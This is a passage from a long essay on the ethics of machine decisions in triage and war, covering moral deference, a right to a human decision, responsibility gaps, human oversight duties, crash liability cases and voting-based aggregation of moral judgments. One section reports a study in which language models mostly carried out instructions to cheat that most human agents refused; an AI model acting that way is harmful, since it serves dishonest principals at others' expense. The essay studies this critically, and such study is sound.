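Suppose Southside puts a physician in charge, and she always adopts the software's choice because she trusts it. The philosopher Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), argues that people who settle moral questions this way lack moral understanding. They may know what is right, but not why. The abilities that make up understanding, on her account, include explaining the reasons in one's own words and working out what to do when the reasons change. Southside's physician may be unable to say why Anna came before Ben, or what she would do if Anna's cancer were in remission. Hills also thinks an act has full moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.

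David Enoch answers this kind of argument in "A Defense of Moral Deference" (2014). He holds that avoiding wronging others is more important than understanding one's own choices. If someone deciding whether to support a war knows that a friend has judged past wars more reliably, he argues, they should follow the friend's judgment. Refusing would expose other people to a greater risk of injustice for the sake of one's own moral achievement.

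When results are equal, Enoch's argument gives the physician no reason to defer, so Hills's argument favours Northside. If the software does better, Ben can fairly ask why he should run a greater risk so that his physician can understand her choice. But Enoch's argument requires evidence that the adviser is more reliable. A hospital can get such evidence for predictions of survival, but not in the same way for the choice between saving the most lives and saving the most years. So the physician may have good reason to trust the software on Ben's chances, but much less reason to trust it on which moral standard to use.

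### A right to a human decision

Some lawyers and philosophers want to protect people from automated decisions by giving them a right to a human one. *The right to human decision*, a paper from a 2026 machine-learning conference, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed this right. The paper distinguishes a right to appeal to a human, a right to opt out of the machine's decision, and a right to exclude machines altogether.

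Under a right of appeal, software decides first and the person affected can ask a human to review the decision. European data protection law includes a right to contest some fully automated decisions. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that an explanation of how a system reached its output does not show whether the system broke a rule, so anyone contesting the output also needs to know which rules apply. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) would let people argue that a rule does not fit their case, even if it works well for most people. It does not base this right on dignity alone, because it considers the concept "too malleable". Appeals work better for a liver list, where patients may wait for months, than for a ventilator that Ben needs within the hour. They also satisfy Susienka only partly, because no person would bear the moral weight of an uncontested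 decision.

Opting out means a person can ask for a human decision before the software decides. The White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" supported this "where appropriate". *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022) asks developers to establish whether people can turn to a human if they feel a system threatens their dignity. Opting out works for a loan because the bank can handle each application separately. Anna and Ben, however, are competing for one ventilator. If Ben wants a physician to decide and Anna wants the software, the hospital cannot respect both wishes.

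The strictest version bans machines from certain decisions, whatever the person affected wants. According to *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018), France's 1978 data protection law originally prohibited decisions with legal effects based solely on an automated profile of a person. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a continuing debate over whether Article 22 of the European regulation is a similar prohibition or only a right to object, although the Court of Justice called it a prohibition in principle in *SCHUFA*. A ban would guarantee that a person decides, but it would stop patients from choosing a machine's decision if they preferred one. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) proposes a milder rule, based on dignity, that people should keep the final say, or at least a power of review, in fields such as healthcare.

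In "A Right to a Human Decision" (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examines the arguments for such a right and rejects them. Susienka mistakenly cites him as an advocate of the right. Cary Coglianese, another law professor, quotes Huq at length and supports him in "A Right to a Better Decision", published in *The Regulatory Review*.

Huq compares machines with real officials, whose decisions can also be biased and hard to understand. Governments often act without giving reasons, as when police stop somebody in the street. A machine may even be better for a person's dignity. Someone who goes before an official may have to watch a powerful stranger judge their flaws in a few minutes, perhaps with dislike, whereas a machine is impersonal. Huq therefore thinks people should have a claim to a well-designed machine decision that respects due process, privacy and equality, and that the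 remedy for a faulty machine is a better machine, not necessarily a human reviewer.

Coglianese goes further and suggests that people may one day demand a right to have machines make decisions where machines decide better. He mentions eBay's automated system for resolving disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. This is weak evidence about triage, since a buyer who loses a dispute can shop elsewhere.

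Defenders of a right to a human decision can fairly reply that Huq describes what is wrong with rushed officials but does not show that machines treat people with respect. However, the right does not give the decision-maker more time. If Northside's physician has two minutes for each patient, Ben may get a human decision without the understanding that Susienka wants for him. Huq's comparison is therefore strongest where the only human decision available is a hurried one.

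Huq and his opponents partly agree about Anna and Ben. Huq accepts that machines may be worse than people at fundamental choices between values, and the choice between saving the most lives and saving the most years seems to be one. Susienka wants public deliberation to determine which decisions people must keep. Neither position supports letting Southside's software choose the standard. Huq and his opponents disagree mainly about who should apply it. *The right to human decision* warns that human and AI decisions will become harder to tell apart as people and machines decide together.

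### What people prefer

Public opinion was against machines making moral decisions before chatbots became common. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). Participants disliked machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Bigman and Gray tried limiting the machine to advice, presenting it as more expert, and presenting it as more able to feel. Some of these changes seemed to help, but the aversion was hard to eliminate.

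For *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 150 Americans to imagine buying a self-driving car for their family and to rank six AI systems that might control it in an unavoidable crash. The instructions described all six as equally accurate, meaning that they would match equally well the decisions the participant would make with enough time and information. The systems differed in whether they reasoned as the participant would want them to, whether their explanations were easy to understand, and whether the owner could change that reasoning.

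Participants preferred a system with human-like reasoning that they could easily understand and change. The same system came second when they could not change it, and an understandable, changeable system with unfamiliar reasoning came third. They ranked the systems in the same order for allocating kidneys. In a separate question about 16 tasks, a clear majority preferred human-like reasoning for five, including advice on moral dilemmas and decisions about whom a missile should target.

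These answers suggest that people care how a machine decides as well as what it chooses. They do not show whether people would rather have a physician decide, because every option was a machine. Participants also answered as the car's buyer or as a hospital administrator, not as the pedestrian or the patient. Susienka's argument is mainly about what the hospital owes Ben, and someone in his position might care more about surviving than about how the system reasons.

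Surveys can help predict whether patients will trust a hospital and whether doctors will use its software, but they cannot prove that a machine's decision is wrong. Sparrow cites public hostility to autonomous weapons to support his view, but Skerker and colleagues answer that people should assess such data critically before treating them as decisive. John Harris, whom Susienka quotes, points out that a preference does not become moral just because millions of people share it. The same applies to a future majority that prefers machines.

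People's attitudes can still affect what a hospital's conduct expresses, because what counts as an insult depends partly on convention. If most patients take an automated decision as a sign that nobody cared about them, a hospital that knows this and automates anyway shows some disregard for them. Huq expects our children to find ordinary what seems dehumanising to us. If he is right, this objection to Southside will weaken, but Susienka's argument will not, because she thinks the hospital owes Ben recognition whether or not he misses it.

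## Who is responsible when a machine chose and a person approved?

Suppose that Southside, where software has been choosing between patients on its own, now requires a physician to approve each choice. The software puts Anna ahead of Ben because it has badly underestimated his chance of recovery. It learned this mistake from a misleading pattern in old records, and no programmer wrote it in. The physician has two minutes and no way to spot the error, so she approves, and Ben dies. When his family ask who is to blame, the developer says it tested the software and published the error rate. The hospital says it put a physician in charge, and the physician says she had no reason to doubt the ranking.

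### The argument for a gap

A responsibility gap arises when blame for a harm seems due but nobody meets the conditions for blame. The term comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias observed that people ordinarily blame the operator if a machine worked as its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it did not. This rule does not fit a machine that keeps learning after it is sold. One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its makers have to permit errors and cannot predict which ones it will make.

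Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Put together, the two papers give roughly this argument:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less its makers, its users or the commander who sends it out can control or foresee what it does in a particular case.
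3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine. (Sparrow links blame to punishment, and thinks that only something that can suffer can be punished.)
4. A machine can therefore do something for which we would blame a person, and leave nobody to blame.

Sparrow adds that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. An army that uses such weapons must then either hold nobody responsible for the deaths they cause or punish an officer for something the officer did not control. Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but are too young to be fully responsible for them.

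The second premise covers fewer systems than it may seem to. A program that adds up SOFA points does not learn, and a hospital can freeze a trained predictor, then test it before using it. Sparrow thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 raised no more difficulty than other long-range weapons. He worried about later machines that would act on something like their own beliefs and values.

### Answering for the risk

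Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that commanders have it. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if, across all relevantly similar situations, it would occur whenever she gives the order and never when she doesn't. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. By this definition, she controlled whether there was a drone overhead that might bomb somebody, but not whether these particular soldiers died, because the drone might have bombed others or nobody.

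Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. He means to kill, though, while the commander may have meant well, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain-rescue commander who sends rangers out to an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is risky, and loses both the climber and a ranger. The rescue commander may deserve no blame, but she still has to explain why she took the risk, and perhaps apologise. If she was reckless or negligent, she deserves blame as well.

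Much of the disagreement with Matthias is about whether foreseeing a rate of error is enough to make someone responsible. Matthias dismisses this in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out a mistake. That is true, but people are often to blame for gambling with others' lives when they could not have known who would lose. If Southside's board knows that the software misjudges one patient in 50, and 1,000 patients a year depend on it, the board should expect it to misjudge 20 of them. The board can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know Ben would be among them. It may have a good justification, for example that physicians working alone would misjudge 40. In that case, it owes his family an explanation but has not wronged him.

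This leaves errors whose frequency nobody could have foreseen, even after proper testing. Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, such as the loss of a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and that society then bears the cost. Sparrow accepts this too, and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to find anyone responsible. But an army that knew its weapons typically behaved in ways nobody could foresee would be reckless to use them, and its commanders would be to blame for doing so. A weapon unpredictable enough to excuse the commander is therefore probably too unpredictable for her to deploy responsibly.

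Other writers reach a similar conclusion by dividing the responsibility. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points out that armies already spread responsibility through a chain of command, and argues that responsibility for an autonomous weapon should be shared among its creators and its civilian and military superiors. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, not a shortage. That seems right in Ben's case, since the developer, the board and the physician each made a choice they can be asked to defend. But if each of them blames the next, it can feel to his family almost as if no one is responsible.

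Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A victim's family would then know whom to approach. Signing can create a duty to answer for the harm and make amends, but it can't make a general guilty of a bombing that she neither ordered nor could have prevented.

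How large the responsibility gap looks depends on how one defines responsibility. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the dispute to an older one about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. If being responsible mainly means owing people an explanation, someone is nearly always responsible. The gap is wider if it means deserving resentment, because a board that took a reasonable risk may not deserve any.

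### Could a gap be welcome?

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, which most philosophers who accept that they exist want to close. A choice is tragic when every option leaves something morally wrong, so that even a person who chooses as well as possible has reason to feel tainted. People can accept that burden, pretend that the choice isn't tragic, or hand the choice to somebody else. Handing it to another person only moves the burden, but a machine doesn't suffer from it. The relief is lost if, for example, a hospital then blames the nearest person, so Danaher argues that people can have it only if they accept some gaps.

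This is a humane argument, and the medical students who wanted automatic scores to relieve the treating physician of guilt would probably agree with it. It applies best when the facts are right and either choice is defensible. The software's mistake about Ben's prognosis was not tragic in this sense, because somebody might have found and corrected it. Neither the physician at the bedside nor the family can tell which kind of case they are in. If nobody has to answer for any of these deaths, nobody has much reason to look for the errors among them. A hospital could release its physicians from guilt over choosing between two patients and still make a named person answer for the accuracy of the predictions.

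### Two conditions for human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions that human control must meet to prevent gaps in responsibility. The phrase "meaningful human control" is also used in treaty talks on weapons.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If surrender is a reason not to shoot, a drone must be able to recognise a surrender and hold its fire. The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands both how it works and what is morally at stake.

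Neither condition requires a person to approve each case. Software that applies New York's colour codes could meet both if it follows the rule reliably and a clinician who understands its weaknesses is accountable for it. Southside's new arrangement may meet neither. The ranking depended on an accidental pattern in the old records, which was not anyone's reason for letting Ben die, and the physician who approved the ranking did not understand what produced it.

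The account also differs from Himmelreich's here. A commander who releases a drone that bombs at random controls the risk in Himmelreich's sense and is answerable for it. But she does not have meaningful control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, because what the drone bombs does not depend on anyone's reasons. Both accounts can be right, because a person can be to blame for giving up control.

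Both conditions are vague on the points that matter most. Nobody fully understands a large neural network, so someone has to decide how much understanding is enough. A system can also track its commanders' reasons when those reasons are bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require it to respond to the relevant *moral* reasons, but people who disagree about morality will then also disagree about whether the system is under control.

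### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known account of people approving targets chosen by a machine in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published "Lavender" in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, early in the war, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said that army staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct, and that commanders then approved the general use of the lists.

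One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in these roles. If one in ten names on the list was wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong there. Listening for a man's voice would not reveal most of these mistakes, which, according to Abraham's sources, included police and civil defence workers whose communication patterns resembled those of militants, and people who shared a name with a militant.

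The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders can't verify either account, and anonymous officers may generalise from their own unit. But the two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because an army's directive can require an independent examination while some of its officers give each name 20 seconds. A log of how long each examination took and how often the analyst rejected a name would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published one.

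If the officers' account is accurate, this was hardly a responsibility gap. The commanders knew the error rate, decided that they could accept it and decided how much checking to require. On Himmelreich's view they are answerable for that risk, and it would be perverse to put most of the blame on the officer with the 20 seconds. Two of the officers also said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. People set that number, if anyone did. (The army says that it weighs military advantage against civilian harm separately for each strike.)

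Sparrow expected commanders to insist on human approval at first but later give it up, because battles would become too fast and the enemy could cut the radio link. He also noted that even a pilot who personally decides to fire may rely entirely on a computer to tell friend from foe. Matthias argues that a medical expert who checked every diagnosis a machine made could take responsibility for it, but that people build these machines for places that have no expert.

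### What approval does to the person who approves

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible overseers feel when software narrows their choices. In an online simulation, 274 participants watched ten videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, such as bad weather, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Everyone saw six actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was selectable. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever the participant chose.

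Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those in any other group. They also felt that they had caused it less and understood it less. These ratings did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four or six options. The single option made people faster and more accurate, but two options gave no measurable gain in accuracy over six. In this experiment, then, the software improved safety only when it left people no actions to choose between. Participants rarely rejected every action. The paper gives the total as 44 of 2,800 decisions, but its counts for the four groups add up to 50.

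Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But the final round suggests that even useless options can make people feel more responsible. No available action could have prevented the crash in that round, yet people with six options felt more responsible than people with one. A company that wanted its overseers to feel answerable could therefore leave a few useless options on the screen. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and think they should not count as oversight.

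The participants were not trained overseers, nobody could get hurt, and the study measured how responsible people felt, which is different from how responsible they were. Participants also held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues find this worrying, because an overseer who takes the machine for a moral agent may assume that it has already considered the ethics. (Their abstract reports that judgments of the AI's responsibility did not vary with the number of options, although their own test found a difference between the groups with one and six.)

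People may also behave worse when they delegate. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants report the results of die rolls, with more pay for higher numbers. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they wrote explicit rules for a program that would report for them, about 75% were. In another version, they only had to set the program's goal on a scale between accuracy and profit, so they could benefit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. Honesty then fell to between 12% and 16%.

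In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, which either a person or a language model carried out. When the instructions called for outright cheating, most of the human agents refused, while the models mostly complied. An explicit ban on cheating in that task worked better than general appeals to ethics. The stakes were small sums of money, so the figures do not apply to a hospital or an army. But the same mechanism could operate there if a manager asks software for shorter stays, or a commander asks for more targets, and neither has to say who should be harmed. None of these people could claim there was a responsibility gap, since they set the goal themselves.

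### The duty to oversee

European law relies heavily on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's high-risk list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, but the Act does not cover military systems.

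Those duties were due to apply to the uses on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, an amending law took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law moved the date for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Once the duties apply, much will depend on how regulators read "effectively". The Act sets no minimum time per case and no rate at which overseers should disagree with the software. Southside could train its physician about automation bias, give her authority to overrule the software and still leave her two minutes per patient.

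### Two crashes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. They had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car's own emergency braking was off while the software drove. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone.

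The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis to charge the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

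Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that the nearest person often absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. That seems a fair description of Tempe, where many people were to blame for Herzberg's death but only Vasquez was held criminally responsible. Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and relied on that one person to stay alert through hours when nothing happened.

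A civil jury in Miami divided responsibility differently. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

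On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the losses at $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

In both cases a distracted driver trusted software that failed to brake. The civil court could divide responsibility into percentages, but the Arizona prosecutors had to decide separately whether each party had committed a crime. Civil law also does more than compensate victims. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so by awarding them the jury in effect blamed Tesla, even though it thought McGee twice as responsible.

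### Liability without fault

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets injured people obtain compensation without proving that anyone was negligent. They have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product.

The directive goes against Matthias's claim that nobody can justly hold a manufacturer liable for what a learning machine does. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. On this reasoning, manufacturers can be liable even for harm they didn't foresee, because they sell the product and profit from it, and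 can insure against the losses and spread the cost over all their customers.

Ben's family would still have to prove that the software was defective and that he would have lived if it had been sound. A wrong prediction is not automatically a defect, because even good software makes some mistakes. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or the causal link, provided the family show that it is likely. Unless national law removes the defence, the company can still avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence leaves a small gap in liability, for roughly the cases Matthias had in mind.

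### Can compensation replace blame?

Razmetaeva and Satokhina (2022), in *AI-Based Decisions and Disappearance of Law*, consider this development dangerous. Following the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, they divide responsibility into attributing an act to somebody, punishing it and compensating for the harm. When nobody can tell who made a decision, only compensation remains, which insurance can cover. A society that relied on compensation alone would treat deaths caused by machines as bad luck to be paid for, and they believe that law itself would then disappear.

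The prediction seems too strong. Legal systems have long compensated some victims without requiring proof of fault, and they still prosecute people. Different bodies can handle compensation and investigation. In New Zealand, a public scheme has compensated accident victims since 1974, and in exchange victims generally cannot sue for those losses. A separate commissioner investigates complaints about health care and can find that a doctor or hospital failed a patient.

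The worry is more convincing where nobody has the second job. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, notes that gaps can make it hard for people to get explanations and apologies as well as compensation. Money doesn't provide an explanation or an apology, and a company that pays quickly may do so partly to avoid explaining. A company that only has to pay may also keep paying if a death costs it less than the change that would prevent it.

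If nobody could have prevented an error, justice probably requires only compensation and an honest account of what went wrong. But it takes an investigation to find out whether anyone could have prevented it. At Southside, someone with access to the logs would have to ask why the software misjudged Ben, who knew its error rate, and who decided that two minutes were enough. If it turned out that a manager had ignored warnings, an insurance payment would not settle what she owes the family. Compensation is even less adequate in war, because although a state can pay for the people it kills unlawfully, the laws of war also depend on commanders expecting that they may personally stand trial.

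## How can people who disagree about ethics set one standard?

An investigation at Southside could establish who chose the hospital's triage rule and who knew its error rate. Ben's family and the hospital's board might still disagree about whether the rule was good, because they hold different moral standards. Software needs one rule for each choice it makes, so somebody has to set one standard despite the disagreement.

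### How deep the disagreement runs

The largest survey on the subject is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Each screen showed a self-driving car with failed brakes that was about to kill one of two groups, and the participant clicked the outcome they preferred. The choices varied in nine ways, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

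Participants most strongly favoured saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the groups differed in age, participants spared the younger one roughly three times out of four. That is a strong preference for a survey, but one choice in four going the other way is a lot of disagreement over a rule about who dies.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern includes Latin America and France. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, where people also cared less about saving humans over pets. Countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more, and people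 in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

These are mostly differences of degree. Nearly half a million participants gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed an average preference. But the participants had chosen to visit the website, so they may not represent their countries. Every death in the scenarios was also certain, which is rarely true on a road.

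In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) raised a more basic objection, that the website made people choose between a man and a woman and never let them say that the car should ignore the difference. They questioned 2,352 Americans and Britons. Among those who had to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but among those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9% did so. About 80% wanted equal treatment for children and elderly people, which agrees with the German ban on weighing personal traits. Equal treatment was the most popular answer except when the groups differed in size.

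In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the one about equality. When Bigman and Gray changed that wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender. Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 users of the website, who had moved sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, although the same users had favoured high-status characters in the crash scenarios. For age, most users still leaned towards the young.

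The website had preset each slider using the person's earlier choices, so someone who left it alone may not have meant much by it. But the pattern was similar among users who had moved the slider in question. People therefore want to save more lives however researchers ask, but their answer on age depends on the question. A carmaker that wanted to follow the public's view of age would program opposite rules depending on which of two competent surveys it used.

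People agree more about general rules. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicts that seven kinds of behaviour count as good everywhere: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting property. According to *Trust and Cooperation*, Curry and two colleagues tested this prediction against ethnographic records of 60 societies. The records almost always mentioned these behaviours and described them as good. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* objects that the theory neglects disgust, which underlies rules about purity.

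Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found a similar mixture of agreement and difference in 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in all 42 countries, but its strength varied.

People who share values can still disagree about how to rank them. Almost everyone may approve of both loyalty to family and fair division, but a physician whose brother needs the only ventilator has to put one first. The people who wrote New York's and Pittsburgh's policies presumably all valued both saving lives and giving people more years of life.

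### A car that holds an election

If people cannot agree on a ranking, they could vote on it. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned Moral Machine data into a program that chooses between crashes. This is aggregation, a method for turning many people's moral judgments into one rule. Their method has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The data contained about 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people, or 14 each.
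2. For each voter, an algorithm estimates a weight for each of 23 features, such as how many people are involved, how many are children and whether they are crossing legally. The voter's score for an outcome is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights, and the further apart two scores are, the likelier the voter is to prefer the higher one.
3. The algorithm averages the weights across all voters.
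4. In a crash, the car scores the available outcomes with the average weights and picks the highest.

The car picks the outcome whose list of features, x, maximises β̄·x. Here β̄ = (β₁ + … + β_N)/N is the average of the N voters' lists of weights, where βᵢ is voter i's list. Averaging in advance matters because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for cases that neither engineering nor law resolves, which might include the case of the two people on the road and the bystander on the pavement.

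Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging shortcut against a slower election, in which they sampled rankings from the individual voters' models and counted points. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten, so averaging gives nearly the same results as polling the modelled voters. The test could not show that the winner was morally right. It also did not show that the models matched the real voters, and the researchers concede that 14 answers may be too few to learn someone's views accurately.

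Averaging voters' weights can overrule the majority. If two voters each give youth a weight of +1 and a third gives it −3, the average is −⅓, so the car favours the old although most voters favour the young. Someone whose answers follow a strong pattern can outweigh people whose answers are less consistent.

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines how averaging voters' weights affects a minority. In one example, 70% of voters care only about one feature and 30% only about another, unrelated one. If all kinds of cases are equally common, the average favours the minority in about 26% of the cases on which the groups disagree. This is slightly less than the minority's share of the population, but much better than under majority voting, where it would always lose. The paper finds that this protection disappears if voters misstate their weights to gain an advantage. Whenever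 their strategies settle into a stable outcome, the majority wins every dispute.

### Public opinion as a tie-breaker

Public judgments have a smaller role in a scheme for kidney exchanges, where patients swap donors who are willing but incompatible with them. Software searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, use the public's preferences only to break ties between sets.

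The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should count, and kept the three most popular kinds: age, health-related behaviour and general health. They then asked 289 people to choose between the eight patient profiles on which Dickerson and colleagues later tested language models. From these choices they estimated a score p for each profile, where the chance that somebody prefers profile i to profile j is pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

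In five-year simulations, the exchange found a match for about 62% of patients with or without the tie-breaker. With it, however, patients with the best-liked profile got a match nearly twice as often as those with the least-liked. A rule that only breaks ties can greatly change a patient's chances, though almost all of the effect here was on pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient.

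Noothigattu and colleagues criticise these scores because they measure how often people prefer a patient, not how much more good it does to save that patient. If nine in ten people would choose a younger patient over an older one, that does not mean the younger one's life is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues found that using evenly spaced scores in the same order made very little difference overall, but could change who gets a kidney in a particular tie. Suppose one set of swaps helps the most and least preferred patients, while another helps two patients with the second most preferred profile. The first set wins by 1.003 to 0.473 under the original scores, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the evenly spaced ones.

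Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants were online workers, and the researchers think that patients, donors, surgeons and policymakers should all contribute.

### When every option loses

Voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three equally large groups rank three standards for allocating livers:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
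|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Life-years | Need | Lottery |
| Group 2 | Need | Lottery | Life-years |
| Group 3 | Lottery | Life-years | Need |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer life-years to need, groups 1 and 2 prefer need to a lottery, and groups 2 and 3 prefer a lottery to life-years. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. Whichever standard the transplant service adopts, two-thirds of the voters would prefer the same alternative.

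Whoever decides the order of the votes can then choose the result. If the service starts with life-years against need, life-years wins but then loses to the lottery. If it starts with need against the lottery, need wins but then loses to life-years.

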